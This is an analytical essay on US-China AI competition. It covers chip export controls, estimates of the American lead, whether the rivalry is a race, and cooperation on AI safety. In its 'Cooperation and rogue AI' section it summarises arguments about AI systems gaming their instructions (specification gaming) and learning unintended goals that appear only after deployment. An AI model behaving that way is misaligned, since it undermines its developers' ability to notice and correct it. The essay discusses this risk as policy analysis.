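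The consultancy, American Global Strategies, is more relevant because it "advises technology firms on geopolitical issues", according to the author's note on its article *Trump is Building American AI Dominance. Tariffs Threaten to Destroy It* (2025). In the article, O'Brien warns that high tariffs on imported semiconductors could delay AI projects, and he supports exemptions for companies that invest in the United States. The note doesn't name any clients, and neither the firm's other notes on O'Brien nor its list of his 2025 articles mentions a client with a stake in chip sales. It would therefore be unfair to treat his conclusions as a service to such a client.

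It is less clear whether the magazine told its readers about the firm. The consultancy's copy of the January essay ends with a note that O'Brien advises corporations through the firm. But the note also mentions his service on the intelligence board in Trump's second term, and that term had not started when the essay appeared. The note was evidently written or updated later, so it can't show what the magazine printed. The firm's entry for the July essay gives only a title, a date and a link. For essays that affect the chip trade, a useful disclosure would include whether the author's firm has clients who make, buy or sell chips, even without naming them.

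### Whether export controls work

The magazine has also published arguments for giving China less. In *Stop Federal Grants from Strengthening China's Military* (2024), Marco Rubio, then a senator and later secretary of state, objected to American research money going to Chinese military science. The article opens with $30 million in Defense Department grants for AI research by a scientist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university that works on weapons for the Chinese military. The Daily Wire's *Rubio Reveals U.S. Taxpayers Funding Chinese Military Experiments* reported that Rubio planned a bill to stop such funding. His position is compatible with O'Brien's, since a government could end the grants and still let Nvidia sell chips to friendly countries.

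Critics often object that chip controls push China to make its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes that case and recommends letting American companies sell into the Chinese market. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) replies that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered technological self-reliance before the controls existed. Selling chips would therefore not have removed the goal, but the controls may still have strengthened the effort, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei.

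More demand does not quickly produce more chips, however. Perry World House reports that China still depends on foreign firms for advanced lithography, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, and uses older tools inefficiently. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing, a speaker noted that Huawei's published plans showed its next chip performing worse than its current one. The speaker did not expect Huawei to field a chip as capable as Nvidia's H200 until 2028. In the short run, the evidence favors those who say that controls are effective.

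Supporters of export controls argue that they slow Chinese AI, not that they stop it altogether. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter republished from The Wall Street Journal, calls the controls a "strategic speed bump" and notes that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called them the company's biggest constraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that controls limit computing power but stresses that DeepSeek still released a high-performing model at far lower cost than its American competitors, partly by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the delay lasts and what the United States does with the time.

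*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's export controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc, and questions whether Washington's control of semiconductor supply gives it as much leverage as advocates claim. Controls also need to be applied consistently. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that chip policy had become less clear after the administration first blocked the H20 in April 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. By then, the debate had also become caught up in a scandal around Jensen Huang, whom the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) identifies as Nvidia's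 former chief executive.

### The size of the American lead

O'Brien wrote in January 2025 that the United States still led China in the specialized chips and software behind AI. He was right, and the US lead in chips is still wide. Its lead in AI models is much smaller. Early in 2025, a City Journal writer reported that most experts he spoke to thought China was no more than six to nine months behind. More recently, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the gap at several months or more.

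Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind by the same measure, so China leads in open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which may matter more to a defense ministry than an average across general tests.

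These estimates use different methods, so the drop from nine months to three is not a reliable measure of how fast China has caught up. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. Even so, an essay that refers to American "dominance" in AI models is describing a lead of months, which a few strong Chinese releases could erase. Opponents of controls can cite the short gap as proof that the controls failed, while supporters can answer that China would have caught up already if it had more chips. Neither claim can be proved from the gap alone, because nobody can observe the same Chinese companies with unlimited access to Nvidia's products.

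### Whether it is a race

Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission that the United States and China appear to be in different AI races. He described American companies as trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, hoping for AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. He said China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. A country could therefore win the first race and still lose the second. Lohn considers China's approach harmful, and accuses the country of theft that helps its industry and undermines American markets.

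O'Brien's essay fits this account better than its title suggests, because he worries mainly about who will sell AI to the rest of the world, which is a contest over reach. Authors go wrong when they use a lead in one contest as evidence about the other, since American companies can have the best model while poorer countries build their services on a free Chinese one. In October 2026, Beijing proposed curbs on its own technology exports, including AI, on national security grounds, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported. Broad curbs would be hard to reconcile with O'Brien's claim that China wants everyone to depend on its AI.

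Other critics look at who benefits from the word "race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea, including a full-page newspaper ad in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". The executives' interest in the claim is a reason to check it, but does not refute it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the more substantial objection that the competition has held up international work on AI safety. If both countries neglect safety because each fears the other, the race could produce the danger it was supposed to prevent.

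### Cooperation and rogue AI

In a 2024 essay for the magazine, *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta argued that powerful AI could pursue goals its makers never intended and that this posed "an unacceptable risk to humanity".

He described two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, a system does what its instructions reward but not what the programmer wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a system behaves well in training but has learned a different goal, which becomes apparent only when conditions change. He recommended much more research, mandatory testing before release and regular audits of the models that use the most computing power. He also wanted the United States to work with China, since American rules could not bind Chinese developers.

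This challenges the main argument's conclusion, because being ahead offers a country little protection if it can't control its most advanced system. De Luca-Baratta's evidence that cooperation is possible was weaker. He relied mostly on declarations, such as the one both governments signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and he mistook a May 2024 meeting of officials in Geneva for a presidential summit. He could now cite a PBS News report that the two governments had made progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. That progress is still well short of shared testing rules, and Hass and Chan suggest starting with a narrower common interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI for attacks.

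Another headline in the magazine, "Don't Tell Hollywood: You Have Little to Fear from a Rogue AI", took the opposite view of the danger. It appears without an author or date on the magazine's page of AI stories, near articles on the Israel-Gaza war, which suggests it dates from late 2023 or 2024. Its reassurance has become harder to accept. In December 2026 Rhodium Group described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as central to the debate over chip controls. Faster improvement would leave people less time to notice and correct a system with the wrong goals.

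The magazine has also published doubts about AI's importance. A late 2024 version of the same page lists "Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Be as Bad—or as Good—as Everyone Thinks" among its most popular stories, directly below "America Can't Afford to Lose the Artificial Intelligence War". The page gives no author or date for either. It also includes "The DOJ's Ill-Conceived Nvidia Investigation", a headline that favors the chip company over the Justice Department.

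### Restraint and the AI race

Authors who want a more restrained foreign policy do not necessarily question the AI race. An essay in The American Conservative, which generally opposes American military intervention, calls continued dominance in AI "potentially existential to preserving the American way of life" and supports export controls on the chips and manufacturing equipment that Chinese firms need. Its reasoning is close to Pottinger's, although he comes from a more hawkish tradition.

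*Spending More on the Military is not a Defense Strategy*, a February 2026 essay in The National Interest, attacked plans for a $1.5 trillion military budget. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, republished it. The essay argues that more money does not amount to a strategy, and a reader could accept that criticism and still want the United States to have the best AI. Chip controls can appeal to advocates of restraint because they might limit a rival's power without sending troops abroad. The security dilemma remains, however, because Beijing may see an attempt to hold back its computing power as a threat and respond by arming faster.
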